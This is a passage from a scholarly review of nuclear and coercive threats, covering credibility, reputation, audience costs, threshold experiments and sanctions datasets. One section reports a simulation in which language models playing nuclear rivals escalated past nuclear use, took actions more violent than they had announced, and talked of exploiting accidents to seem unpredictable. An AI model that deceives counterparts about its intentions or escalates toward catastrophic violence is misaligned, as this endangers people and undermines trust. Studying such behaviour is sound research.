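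The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation can't by itself explain why the United States held back from using nuclear weapons, since it also held back against opponents that had none. In her account, leaders came to regard first use as wrong, not just unwise. If she is right, a target should discount a nuclear threat even when the weapons would be militarily useful. If leaders are only following a convenient rule, they may drop it once the stakes are high enough. The history doesn't clearly show which explanation is right. In the case of Korea, Schelling thought there might be more than enough reasons for non-use, and he didn't recall that protecting a tradition was an important one at the time.

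As Schelling pointed out, every case he discussed involved the possible use of nuclear weapons against a country that had none, so the record doesn't show what a nuclear power would do if another were about to destroy it. Nuclear weapons can deter even when their use is very unlikely. If the harm to the target from the attack in the calculation were 1,000 instead of 100, the remaining probability of 0.03 would be more than enough. Schelling believed that states had successfully used these weapons to influence one another for sixty years, and that Soviet power had deterred NATO from intervening in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

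### Do targets consult the record?

All of this depends on targets judging a threatener by its past, and Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that they often don't. He drew on psychological research suggesting that people attribute conduct they dislike to a person's character and conduct they like to circumstances. Observers therefore call an adversary resolute when it stands firm, which they dislike, but conclude that the situation left it no choice when it backs down, which they welcome. On this view a state can hardly acquire a reputation for weakness among its enemies, and fighting to avoid one is a waste of lives. His evidence came from European crises before the First World War.

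Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), reached a similar conclusion in a different way. He argued that in a serious crisis leaders ask whether the opponent has the power to carry out its threat and whether its interests justify doing so. Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin from 1958 and let them pass, but Press found that American and British officials kept taking his threats seriously as Soviet nuclear strength grew. Yet the same leaders worried a great deal that backing down would damage their own credibility.

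If Press is right, the lack of a precedent matters much less. Opponents can believe a threat to do something unprecedented if the threatener is able to carry it out and has enough at stake, and even a perfect record won't help if it has too little at stake. Press's view also fits the Kreps-Wilson model better than one might expect, because reputation works in that model only when rivals are unsure of the chain's payoffs. If everyone could see a state's interests, and everyone knew that everyone could, they would learn nothing new from its past behaviour.

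Interests are rarely that visible, though. A target can count a government's missiles but has to guess how much that government cares about an island. Later defenders of reputation add that its effects are hard to find in decisions made during a crisis. Challengers consider a state's record before deciding whether to start a crisis, so a state with a strong reputation may face few challenges, mostly from opponents who had already taken that reputation into account. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested this idea statistically. Frank Harvey and John Mitton, in *Fighting for Credibility* (2016), also argued that American conduct in earlier interventions affected how later opponents judged its threats.

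The objection about crises is a good one, and both sides could be partly right. Past conduct could influence who gets challenged even if power and interests matter most once a crisis has begun. Neither view gives a reason to believe a state that threatens nuclear war over something minor, since it has never done such a thing and has no interest large enough to justify it.

### Whose reputation?

A reputation for resolve may belong to a state or to its leader. Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth argued in 2018 that it attaches to whoever had the most influence over the decision to stand firm or back down. If a president overrules his advisers and backs down, observers should expect less resolve from him but not necessarily from his successor. If he did what any president would have done, they should expect less resolve from the country. Danielle Lupton, in *Reputation for Resolve*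 (2020), argued that opponents form a view of each new leader from his early words and actions and are then slow to change it.

In the Kreps-Wilson model, a chain that gives way once permanently loses its reputation for toughness. A state that changes its leader may get a second chance, but it may also lose a reputation that the last leader made sacrifices to build. Leaders also have shorter horizons than states, and one who expects a single dispute before leaving office can't rely on a slight suspicion of toughness to deter a challenger. Patience matters in the model too. If *a* is 2, a chain that values the next town less than a third as much as the present one gives way at the first challenge. A leader who doesn't care what happens to his successor has much the same incentive to give way.

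This favours threats that rest on a country's lasting interests or on an institution that outlives its leaders. A leader's reputation for being a madman is personal and ends when he leaves office. The record of nuclear non-use, at the other extreme, is shared by all nuclear states. Johnson cited the restraint of every nuclear power, and Schelling wondered whether Israel would have held back in 1973 if Nixon had used nuclear weapons in Vietnam. A new leader inherits that record, and any nuclear threat he makes has to be convincing despite it.

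## Experiments with people and language models

An experimenter can describe an imaginary crisis, make the threat more or less vague, and ask people how likely they think the threatened response is. Researchers can't vary the threat in a past crisis to see what changes. The participants' answers are a direct estimate of *p*, the probability that determines whether a threat deters.

### Explicit and ambiguous threats

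*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) used an imaginary war in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces there or send strike aircraft against them. In the ambiguous version, he adds only that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack. In the two explicit versions, he threatens to respond by launching at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one of these, Putin would make the final decision, and in the other, a computer would launch automatically.

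The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British participants. They all read the ambiguous threat and then one of the explicit ones. After the ambiguous threat, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. That rose to 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft anyway fell from 54 to 45 per cent. It also fell for kinds of military help that Putin hadn't forbidden.

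A second study, of about 1,060 members of the public, again found explicit threats more credible and more effective. A third study, in October 2024, put the questions to 117 British members of Parliament.

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
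| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses one by mistake | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The explicit threats had a smaller effect on the MPs. A threat deters only when *p* exceeds *g*/*h*, so raising *p* from 34.3 to 38.5 per cent makes a difference only if the target's gain is between 34.3 and 38.5 per cent of the harm. Even so, the share of MPs willing to cross the line was 13.3 percentage points lower after the automated threat than after the ambiguous one.

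This is good evidence that naming the response makes a threat easier to believe, but it doesn't show whether clear triggers matter, because every version forbade the same missiles and aircraft. The ambiguous warning, which said that radar could detect an attack, was also barely a threat. In the explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, so respondents learned about his preparations as well as his words.

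The order of the questions is another weakness. The ambiguous version always came first, and some people may have raised their estimates because they thought they were expected to give a higher number for the second, more alarming version. Schwartz and Horowitz cite methodological studies that found little distortion from this kind of design, but using a separate group for each threat would have ruled this out.

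In the first study, explicit Russian threats also increased support for British defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Even if such threats win one crisis, the country that made them may face a better-armed opponent in the next.

### Do vague threats trap the people who make them?

An explicit threat should be more believable if the threatener has more to lose by not carrying it out. Schwartz and Horowitz based this part of their argument on an experiment by Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondrej Rosendorf (2023), who tested Sagan's commitment trap on 1,001 American adults.

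In the story, the American president learns that North Korea is about to use chemical weapons. He just announces this, promises a devastating response with "all military options" on the table, or explicitly threatens to use nuclear weapons. North Korea then attacks the Japanese island of Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. The president retaliates with either nuclear or conventional weapons, and the participants rate his handling of the crisis.

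A president who retaliated conventionally lost no measurable approval if he had made the vague threat, but lost approval if he had made the explicit one. After the vague threat, people preferred a conventional response to a nuclear one. Neither threat made them more eager for nuclear retaliation. So the public didn't push the president into the trap that Sagan feared, at least when the threat was vague. A real president might still feel trapped because he cares what allies think or misjudges the voters.

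The president in this experiment always retaliated in some way. People accepted a conventional strike after a vague threat, but saw it as backing down if he had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. This is a disadvantage of announcing a fixed penalty, because a smaller response may no longer satisfy the public even if it is the sensible one.

The researchers also asked 151 Americans how likely various responses were after each threat. Participants rated nuclear retaliation only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the vague one, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The vague threat shown to the Americans was far more menacing than Putin's remark about radar, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the British ones. Naming the weapon may add little when people already understand the hint. With so few participants, the follow-up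 could also have missed a moderate difference.

### Handing the decision to a computer

The British experiments also tested whether people find a threat more credible when a machine, rather than a leader, controls the response. In the first study, people put the chance of nuclear use after a violation 12.3 percentage points higher when the response was automatic than when Putin made the decision. The share who strongly opposed crossing the line was also higher, at 20 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent.

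But people also thought the automatic system was more likely to launch by mistake. Their estimate of the risk of a launch even if NATO respected the line rose by more than 13 points. This risk of suffering the harm despite complying is *q*, and deterrence depends only on the gap between *p* and *q*. If automation raises both by about the same amount, complying protects the target no better than before, so automation shouldn't strengthen deterrence.

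Respondents nevertheless became more reluctant to cross the line. Perhaps they thought only about what their own side might set off, and ignored the danger they would face anyway. Or the idea of a computer with nuclear weapons may have frightened them. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that increased credibility accounted for more than a quarter of the effect on people's willingness to defy the threat, so other explanations may account for much of it.

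The second study left out the statement that the computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. Among the MPs, automation barely changed the estimate of *p*, but support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated.

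Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less certain about their estimates, or thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down to a machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. The evidence that automation helps a threatener is therefore weaker than the evidence that being explicit does.

In the scenario, intelligence agencies also confirm that the system is switched on, so Putin doesn't have the difficult task of convincing others that it is. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the published version of the work, suggests that a threatener might demonstrate the system or make public and private statements about it. It accepts that the target may still doubt the claim, particularly if the stakes look too low to justify the risk. An opponent that wouldn't believe a threat of nuclear war over a minor issue might also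 doubt that anyone had built a machine to start one.

### What voters punish

Tomz (2007) began the experiments on audience costs with *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. He put imaginary crises in opinion surveys and compared reactions to a leader who threatened force and backed down with reactions to one who had made no threat. People disapproved more of the leader who made the empty threat under a wide range of conditions, and their disapproval grew with the level of escalation. This is close to Fearon's model, in which backing down does a leader more harm as a confrontation goes on.

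A leader in a crisis also has to consider what voters would think of a war. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had measured the penalty for backing down without comparing it with the penalty for fighting. Their two survey experiments measured presidential approval after every outcome, including war. The political damage from a war adds to *c*, so an audience cost can exist but be too small to make a threat credible.

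The comparison with a silent leader has another problem. A leader who bluffs has threatened force and then failed to use it, and people might dislike either action. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, distinguish the penalty for threatening force at all, which they call a belligerence cost, from the traditional penalty for inconsistency.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of voters approve of a leader who stays silent, 50 per cent approve if he threatens and then fights, and 45 per cent approve if he threatens and then backs down. The usual comparison, between staying silent and backing down, puts the audience cost at 15 points. But he loses 10 of those points by making the threat, even if he carries it out, so only the other 5 matter when he decides whether to do so.

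The belligerence cost is therefore a sunk cost, in Fearon's terms. Accepting some unpopularity to make a threat may show an opponent that the leader is serious, but it gives the leader no reason to carry out the threat. Kertzer and Brutger conclude that earlier experiments may have exaggerated how much people care about inconsistency.

*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also questions the evidence that voters who disapprove of empty threats are defending their country's reputation. It argues that the stories used in earlier surveys did not separate different reasons for disapproval. For example, a leader who makes a threat he won't carry out may look incompetent even to someone who cares nothing about national honour.

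The usual explanation for why people punish leaders who make empty threats is that they dislike inconsistency. If so, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. A 2015 experiment by Levy and colleagues found that they did. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint, repeated that experiment in the summer of 2021 and again found a penalty for abandoning a threat, but none for breaking a promise to stay out. The evidence for the penalty for empty threats is therefore stronger than the evidence that inconsistency explains it.

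Voters don't always punish a leader for backing down. In *Trade Rage*, Clark (2021) asked Americans about a president who threatens to raise tariffs. They disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down, apparently because they didn't want to pay higher prices. Such a threat doesn't commit the president to act. If voters are relieved when he drops it, *r* falls, and a foreign government that reads the polls should believe him less.

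This result matters for graded threats because governments can impose tariffs in small steps. A small penalty is easier to carry out, but voters who pay for it may prefer no penalty at all. All these surveys also measure approval shortly after an imaginary event. Snyder and Borghard found few leaders punished in real crises, which suggests that voters' other concerns often outweigh the effect.

### When nobody knows where the line is

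A vague trigger raises a different problem from a vague response. The clearest experiments on it concern climate change. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten play for real money. Each player could keep the money or contribute it to a common effort, and everyone suffered a large loss if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold.

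Players could first discuss a target through proposals and non-binding pledges. The threshold was exactly 150 units in some groups, but in others it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and players learned it only after contributing. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew the size of the loss.

Groups that knew the threshold usually cooperated well enough to avoid the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little to reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse. Players could still agree on a sensible common goal but then fail to contribute enough to reach it.

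A simplified version shows why. Suppose each unit costs its contributor 1, and each of the ten players loses 15 if the group falls short. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the others have contributed 149, a player who pays 1 for the last unit saves himself 15, so it is in his interest to pay.

If the threshold is instead equally likely to be any whole number from 101 to 200, each unit the group contributes beyond 100 lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 1.5 to the whole group but only 0.15 to the player who contributes the unit. Each player would therefore rather let someone else contribute, and the group falls short.

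The amount of uncertainty also matters. With ten possible thresholds, an extra unit within that range lowers the risk by ten percentage points and is worth 1.5 to the contributor, so he contributes it. With twenty possible thresholds, it is worth only 0.75, which is too little for him to contribute it. In this example, cooperation becomes much harder once there are more than fifteen possible thresholds.

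Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) by varying the width of the range. Groups often stayed safe when the range was narrower than a certain width, but almost always failed when it was wider. Reducing the uncertainty therefore doesn't help if the range remains too wide. Even an exact threshold doesn't guarantee success, because a player who expects the others to contribute very little has no reason to contribute either.

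Unlike a natural threshold, a threat depends on someone deciding that the penalty is worth carrying out. In the experiments, the loss always followed if the group fell short, so *p* after a violation was 1. A person who threatens with a vague line may also find an excuse not to respond, which would weaken the threat further.

However, the collapse of cooperation depends on having several players. Suppose a single player made all the contributions and would lose 300 if they fell short of the threshold. Past 100, each extra unit costs him 1 and is worth 3, so he goes on to 200, which removes the danger and is less than the 300 he would otherwise risk losing. With a known threshold of 150, he would have stopped there, so uncertainty about the threshold makes him more careful. If ten players shared the same loss equally, each unit would still cost 1 but would be worth only 0.3 to the player who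 paid for it.

These experiments suggest that vague lines can fail against groups whose members can each gain by pushing a little further. They give much less reason to think that a vague line fails against one state with a single government. That state may stay well short of the line if it believes the threatener will respond.

A difference in what people were unsure about may explain why the climate games seem to contradict the British surveys. An uncertain penalty did little harm in the games, where players knew that some loss would follow and were unsure only how large it would be. A vague response weakened the threat in the surveys, where Putin's warning left people unsure whether he would do anything at all.

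### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Survey respondents usually read a few paragraphs and give their opinion, without having to make a threat, see how the other side reacts and decide what to do next. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated that process with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have replaced all three, so the results may not apply to current ones.

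Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both models wrote an assessment of the crisis and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved simultaneously.

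The models chose from 30 actions described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action but did not show the models the scores. Nuclear signalling began at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450 and strategic nuclear threats at 850, while all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent action, and only that model was told that this was an accident.

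Nuclear moves rarely made the opponent de-escalate. Payne could observe what followed 268 actions at the nuclear level, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them. They did so after 18 per cent of actions at the tactical level or above. The players that succeeded had already acted on their threats.

That fits the idea that a record makes threats believable, but it is weak evidence because Payne didn't assign records at random. A model that had already used force might have been winning for other reasons, and its opponent could then have retreated because it was losing.

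The 25 per cent figure is also a poor measure of deterrence. A deterrent threat succeeds if the opponent stays where it is, but this measure counts only de-escalation, which is closer to compellence. Judging the effect of nuclear moves would also require knowing how often the models de-escalated after conventional ones.

GPT-5.2's games show how a record can mislead. In games without a deadline it was restrained, and it lost all four against the other models. In games with a deadline it won six of eight, and its median peak score rose from 175 to 900. On the final turn of one game, Gemini's written assessment cited GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it announced. On that turn, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war.

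In the chain-store game, a weak chain gives way in the last town because it has no future reputation to protect. GPT-5.2, by contrast, often became more violent near the end. A player about to lose has little to gain from saving its forces, so it gives up less by responding, even as the reputational reason to respond disappears. But the deadline games also used different stories, so Payne can't completely separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

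Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, but 70 per cent of its middle-level moves and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more violent than announced. Its opponents did not adjust, although they had information about its earlier behaviour. Opponents may therefore trust a player's larger announcements too much because it honoured its smaller ones.

Payne also argues that high credibility on both sides sped up escalation instead of preventing it. His evidence includes a game that Claude played against itself, which reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. But GPT-5.2, which also had high credibility, played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini, which had low credibility, reached the nuclear level on the first turn of its game against itself. These three games don't support a general rule about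 credibility.

### A line the models recognised and crossed

All three models described nuclear use as different in kind from conventional fighting, yet 95 per cent of the games went past 450, the score for tactical nuclear use. Recognising a line does little to restrain either side unless each expects the other to stop there and thinks it would lose something important by crossing.

The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often the models actually used nuclear weapons. A strategic nuclear threat scores 850, well above tactical use, so a model could pass 450 through a threat alone. In one explanation, Claude described such a threat as staying below actual nuclear use.

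The models were more reluctant to choose all-out war. Claude never reached it, and Gemini deliberately chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made its choice more violent. Payne concludes that the models put the critical line at total destruction, well above the first use of a nuclear weapon.

Those accidents show how brinkmanship can fail. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen an action short of all-out war, but the accident led to all-out war. About 86 per cent of the games included at least one accident. The models sometimes wrote about using an accident to look dangerously unpredictable, much as the madman theory recommends, but the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident and might escalate further in response.

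No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When models de-escalated, they only reduced the violence. The simulation is therefore a poor test of threats that require the target to hand something over. The way developers trained the models could explain why they never conceded, but the game itself may also have discouraged compromise.

The instructions influenced how the models played. In some stories, a model read that its opportunity might not come again, and the models repeated this when explaining their attacks. Describing one leader as unpredictable encouraged the behaviour that Payne compares to a madman strategy. The game also let a player win by knocking out its opponent with nuclear weapons, whereas real leaders would consider the deaths on both sides as well as the territory they had gained.

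Some evidence suggests that people would play differently. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's own games had no human players for comparison. They are better evidence of how particular models respond to particular instructions than of how governments respond to threats.

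### From imaginary threats to real ones

A survey is better at comparing two threats than at estimating the real probability of either response. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent after an explicit threat, but that figure is not a reliable guide to what a British cabinet would estimate in a war, when ministers would have intelligence reports, military advice and private messages from Moscow, and would have to live with the result. The increase of about four percentage points over the ambiguous threat is more informative, because the same MPs judged both.

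Surveys can also reveal doubts that politicians have reason to hide. A few weeks after the MPs answered, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that irresponsible Russian rhetoric would not deter Britain from supporting Ukraine. Admitting fear would encourage more threats, so a government's public statements are a poor measure of *p*.

Players in the threshold games could lose real money and had to depend on one another, so their choices are better evidence about free riding than questionnaire answers would be. But losing some money in a laboratory is not much like losing a city, and fear might make people either more careful or less able to cooperate. The experiments with language models could cover much longer disputes, with records and accidents, but the models had no stakes outside the game.

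None of these experiments compares a fixed penalty with one that grows with the offence. A direct test would keep the forbidden act the same and tell one group of participants that any violation brings a single severe penalty. Another group would see a published schedule of penalties that starts small and ends with the same severe one. Both groups would estimate how likely violations of different sizes are to draw a response, then choose how far to go, with their own money at stake.

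Someone else would have to play the threatener and pay to carry out each penalty. The British surveys only described Putin in a story, and in the climate games nobody had to decide whether to impose the loss. A threatener who has to spend 6 to avoid losing 4 might look for an excuse not to punish, and the experiment would show whether a small penalty made such excuses less tempting.

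## Statistical studies of threats, seizures and reputation

States that want territory usually take it without threatening anyone first. *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (Altman 2017) finds 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory by fait accompli, and only 13 publicly declared threats that made a state hand territory over. Russia, for example, occupied and annexed Crimea, gambling that this wouldn't start a war, rather than threatening to attack Ukraine unless it gave up the peninsula.

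Seizures account for about 90 per cent of these 125 gains, but that doesn't mean they are nine times as likely to succeed as threats. States may have tried to seize land more often than to gain it by threats, and the count leaves out threats made in private. A seizure may also not last. Argentina took the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 and lost them within three months.

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a "gray area", either a place with an ambiguous border or an island between two states' core territories. Seizures there were more likely to succeed without provoking a war. This fits the argument that a commitment is weaker when observers can't agree on whether anyone crossed a line. But states also tend to have rival claims to such places, so they may seize them partly because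 they want them more.

Altman's more recent data cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to *Dan Altman: Taking Territory*, a notice of his book from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center (2026), large conquests have become rarer since 1945 but small seizures have continued. Before 1945, a state attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory, whereas now it more often seizes a small area and tries to avoid a war. Miscalculated seizures have still set off many of the wars since 1945.

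One would expect this pattern if states believed threats to resist a large invasion but doubted threats to fight over a small strip of land. But the threats may not have caused it, since large conquests may have become less attractive for other reasons, such as the difficulty of governing a hostile population.

A state can therefore have a fully credible line against invasion and still lose an island. In a talk for the American research company NSI (2018), Altman argued that a state able to deter an all-out attack may still be unable to deter a fait accompli, and that a clear declaratory policy is "no panacea". He recommended concentrating on deterring and reversing small seizures rather than defending against them.

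Suppose, with invented numbers, that an island is worth 4 to a challenger. The defender threatens a war that would harm the challenger by 100, but the challenger sees only a 1 per cent chance that the defender would start a war over it, so seizing the island brings an average gain of 3. Now suppose the defender instead has a small force that would certainly try to retake the island and would have a 70 per cent chance of success. The challenger then has a 30 per cent chance of keeping the island, which is worth 1.2 on average. If the fighting also harms the challenger by 2, it loses 0.8 on average and should leave the island alone.

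Altman thought a tripwire was often the best tool against small seizures, with West Berlin as the precedent. But he warned that deploying one can itself provoke an adversary, and that American tripwires may not be worth the risks and costs. Reiter's doubt that a few deaths would force a country into war also applies here.

### Specific demands and open consequences

Economic sanctions are easier to divide into small steps than wars are, so they might be better for comparing discrete and graded threats. *The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, 1971–2000* (Morgan, Bapat and Krustev, 2009) presented data on 888 cases in which states threatened or imposed sanctions to change another state's policy. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) expanded the data to 1,412 cases over a longer period.

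Each case has one target but may have several senders, the states that make the threat. A case begins with a threat, or with sanctions if no threat came first, and ends when the target satisfies the sender or the sender gives up. If the coders find no further mention of a threat for a year, they treat the case as over. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. Those 567 include cases in which the target gave way to the threat, so they weren't all bluffs.

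The coders also recorded how specific the threats and demands were. In a later study of the Cuban missile crisis, Altman used the 2009 data to report that 74 per cent of threats were specific about what the target had to do, and that these threats succeeded more often. Only 47 per cent were specific about the consequences. Snyder and Borghard found a similar preference for open-ended consequences in military crises.

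This is weak evidence that a clear demand makes a threat work. A sender may be specific when it wants something small, such as the removal of one tariff, and vague when it wants a government to treat its citizens better. The smaller demand would probably succeed more often however the sender worded it. Nearly half of the 1,412 cases are purely trade disputes, and we may not learn much from them about threats over security.

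The 47 per cent figure also doesn't show how many senders threatened a single fixed penalty, because a published schedule of rising tariffs is specific too.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) compiles 210 cases in which one or more states demanded that another change the status quo and threatened to use military force if it refused. The demand had to be explicit and require a material change. A threat against two states counts as two cases, as with the Soviet threat against Britain and France during the 1956 Suez crisis. A long list of demands backed by a single threat, such as the one Japan sent China in 1936, counts as one case.

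Sechser left out ambiguous and implicit demands because they might fail only through misunderstanding. That makes sense for his purpose, but it leaves no vague demands to compare with the clear ones. He also excluded cases in which a state had already taken what it wanted and then told the other side to accept the loss. In 1996, for instance, Greece and Turkey took turns planting their flags on a disputed island and warning each other to drop the claim. His data therefore omit what is, according to Altman, the most common way states gain territory.

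He casts doubt on the idea that compellence needs a deadline, reporting that compellent threats rarely set an explicit one because leaders often prefer to stay flexible.

Most red lines are deterrent threats, so even a firm result about compellence might not apply to them. Sechser lists several reasons why scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence, including the humiliation of giving in and the fear of inviting further demands. Deterrence and compellence can also be hard to tell apart. Washington meant its threats against China in the 1950s to deter an attack on Taiwan. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that Beijing saw the same threats as compellent, because they aimed to make China accept an unnatural division of the country.

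None of these datasets codes threats as discrete or graded, and no other dataset seems to. Coders would have to record whether the announced penalty depended on the size of the offence. They couldn't do this for many threats, because the threatener never said what the penalty would be.

### The threats that nobody tests

Even with such a code, a selection effect would make it hard to learn from past crises which kind of threat works better. Targets mostly defy the threats they doubt, so the most credible threats are rarely tested, and a list of crises contains too many weak ones.

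Suppose, with invented numbers, that states make 200 threats, each with a penalty that would harm the target by 10. If defied, the threatener has a 0.9 chance of responding for half of the threats, which are strong, and a 0.2 chance for the other half, which are weak. The targets know which threats are strong, and their gains from defiance are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A target therefore defies a strong threat only if it would gain more than 9, and a weak one only if it would gain more than 2.

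| | Strong threats | Weak threats | All threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Defied | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Carried out after defiance | 9 | 16 | 25 |

A historian who studied only the 90 crises would find that threateners carried out 28 per cent of their threats. If targets had defied all 200 threats, the figure would have been 55 per cent. The historian would also see no successful deterrence, although 110 of the threats had worked.

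The crises are also misleading because only a very determined target defies a strong threat. Suppose that in all 90 crises the threatener unexpectedly mobilizes its army, which convinces the target that the chance of a response is now 0.95. Any target that would gain less than 9.5 then withdraws. This includes 75 of the 80 targets that defied a weak threat, but only 5 of the 10 that defied a strong one. Looking strong had prevented nine-tenths of the possible challenges, but the historian might conclude from these crises that it helps to have looked weak beforehand.

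Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) start from this problem in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* and look at what each side learns from the other's moves once a crisis has begun. They studied 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 and coded whether the challenger's opening act, the defender's response and the challenger's reply were violent.

In the crises studied, each side was more likely to answer violence with violence and restraint with restraint when the stakes were low. Escalating to make the other side back down is therefore unlikely to work in a minor dispute. This gives some support to answering a small offence with a mild penalty. However, responses were classed only as violent or non-violent, which puts a border skirmish in the same category as a full-scale attack, so the results can't show whether a small amount of force works better than a large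 one. Defenders may also have chosen non-violent responses in crises that were less dangerous to begin with.

Successful threats are hard to count in the sanctions data. The United States in effect threatens sanctions against every country that might sponsor terrorism or explode a nuclear device. Morgan and colleagues count such a standing threat only when a country violates the conditions. Counting every compliant country as a success would have vastly overstated the power of threats, since most of these countries never meant to do either. But their rule also leaves out any country that wanted to do so and held back because of the threat.

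Military data have the same gap. Sechser points out that some of the most important deterrent threats, such as the threat to fight an invader, work without anyone stating them.

### Challenges after backing down

Including years without a crisis as well as years with one can reduce the selection problem. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) uses this approach to test whether states that back down face more challenges afterwards. Each observation is a pair of countries in one year, with one as the possible challenger and the other as the possible target, so a challenge by France to Germany is counted separately from a challenge by Germany to France.

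The study used a dataset of 2,332 militarized incidents from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to violent conflict. It coded a state as having a bad reputation if the state had yielded in a dispute without using force. That reputation had full weight in the following year and lost a tenth of that weight each year after, so it disappeared after a decade.

A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that hadn't yielded in the previous ten years, after adjusting for the number of disputes each had recently been in. Without that adjustment, it was more than two and a half times as likely, so part of the raw difference arises because some countries are involved in more disputes.

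Challenges are rare, so doubling the risk may not sound like much. If each possible challenger has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a dispute in a given year, yielding raises that to about 2 in 1,000. But a country with 50 possible challengers would see its yearly risk of facing at least one rise from about 5 per cent to nearly 10. (These base rates are invented.)

Standing firm seemed to help too. A country with no military victory in the previous ten years was 50 per cent more likely to face a challenge than one that had used force and won the year before. This result is less robust, since it disappears without the adjustment for past disputes.

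Other countries also appeared to learn from retreats they had only watched. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo excluded the challenger that a country had yielded to, yielding still raised the risk of a challenge by about 60 per cent. A country that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over other issues had a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges, so a state that gives way over a trade route may do little damage to its credibility in border disputes.

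These results conflict with the view of Mercer and Press that past retreats matter little. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think these critics looked for evidence in the wrong period, and cite the Falklands as an example. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, concluded from British conduct over Suez in 1956 and later over Rhodesia that Britain would bargain rather than fight. Argentine officials discussed this record before they invaded. A historian who read only what they said during the crisis would find them insisting that Britain didn't value the islands enough to fight, but wouldn't learn where they got that idea.

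However, states don't yield at random. A government losing control at home might yield in one dispute and be challenged in the next, even if nobody drew a lesson from the first. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo adjusted for military strength, alliances, type of government and distance, and the effect remained when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. A purely accidental link is therefore less likely, but they couldn't measure everything that other governments could see.

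Their coding also bears on graded threats. The main analysis didn't count a state as having a bad reputation if it used some force before yielding. When they used measures that did count such states, the effect was sometimes weaker. A limited response may therefore protect part of a state's reputation even when it fails, although this is a tentative reading of a check they ran for another purpose.

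A change of leader made no measurable difference to the risk of a challenge. But according to the more recent *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, scholars increasingly agree that reputations attach to leaders as well as states, partly because of Lupton's 2020 book. That isn't a new test of the same data, and both findings could be right. Challengers may assume that a new leader will behave like the last one until they have seen him act.

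## Red lines in four crises

Statistics on threats leave out most of what happens inside a crisis, such as what a leader meant by a warning and how his opponent understood it. Researchers use process tracing to try to recover these details. They work out what should have happened at each step if an explanation is right, then look for evidence of it in minutes, cables and recordings. For example, if a government gave way because it feared punishment, its leaders should have talked about that fear before they gave way, not just in their memoirs.

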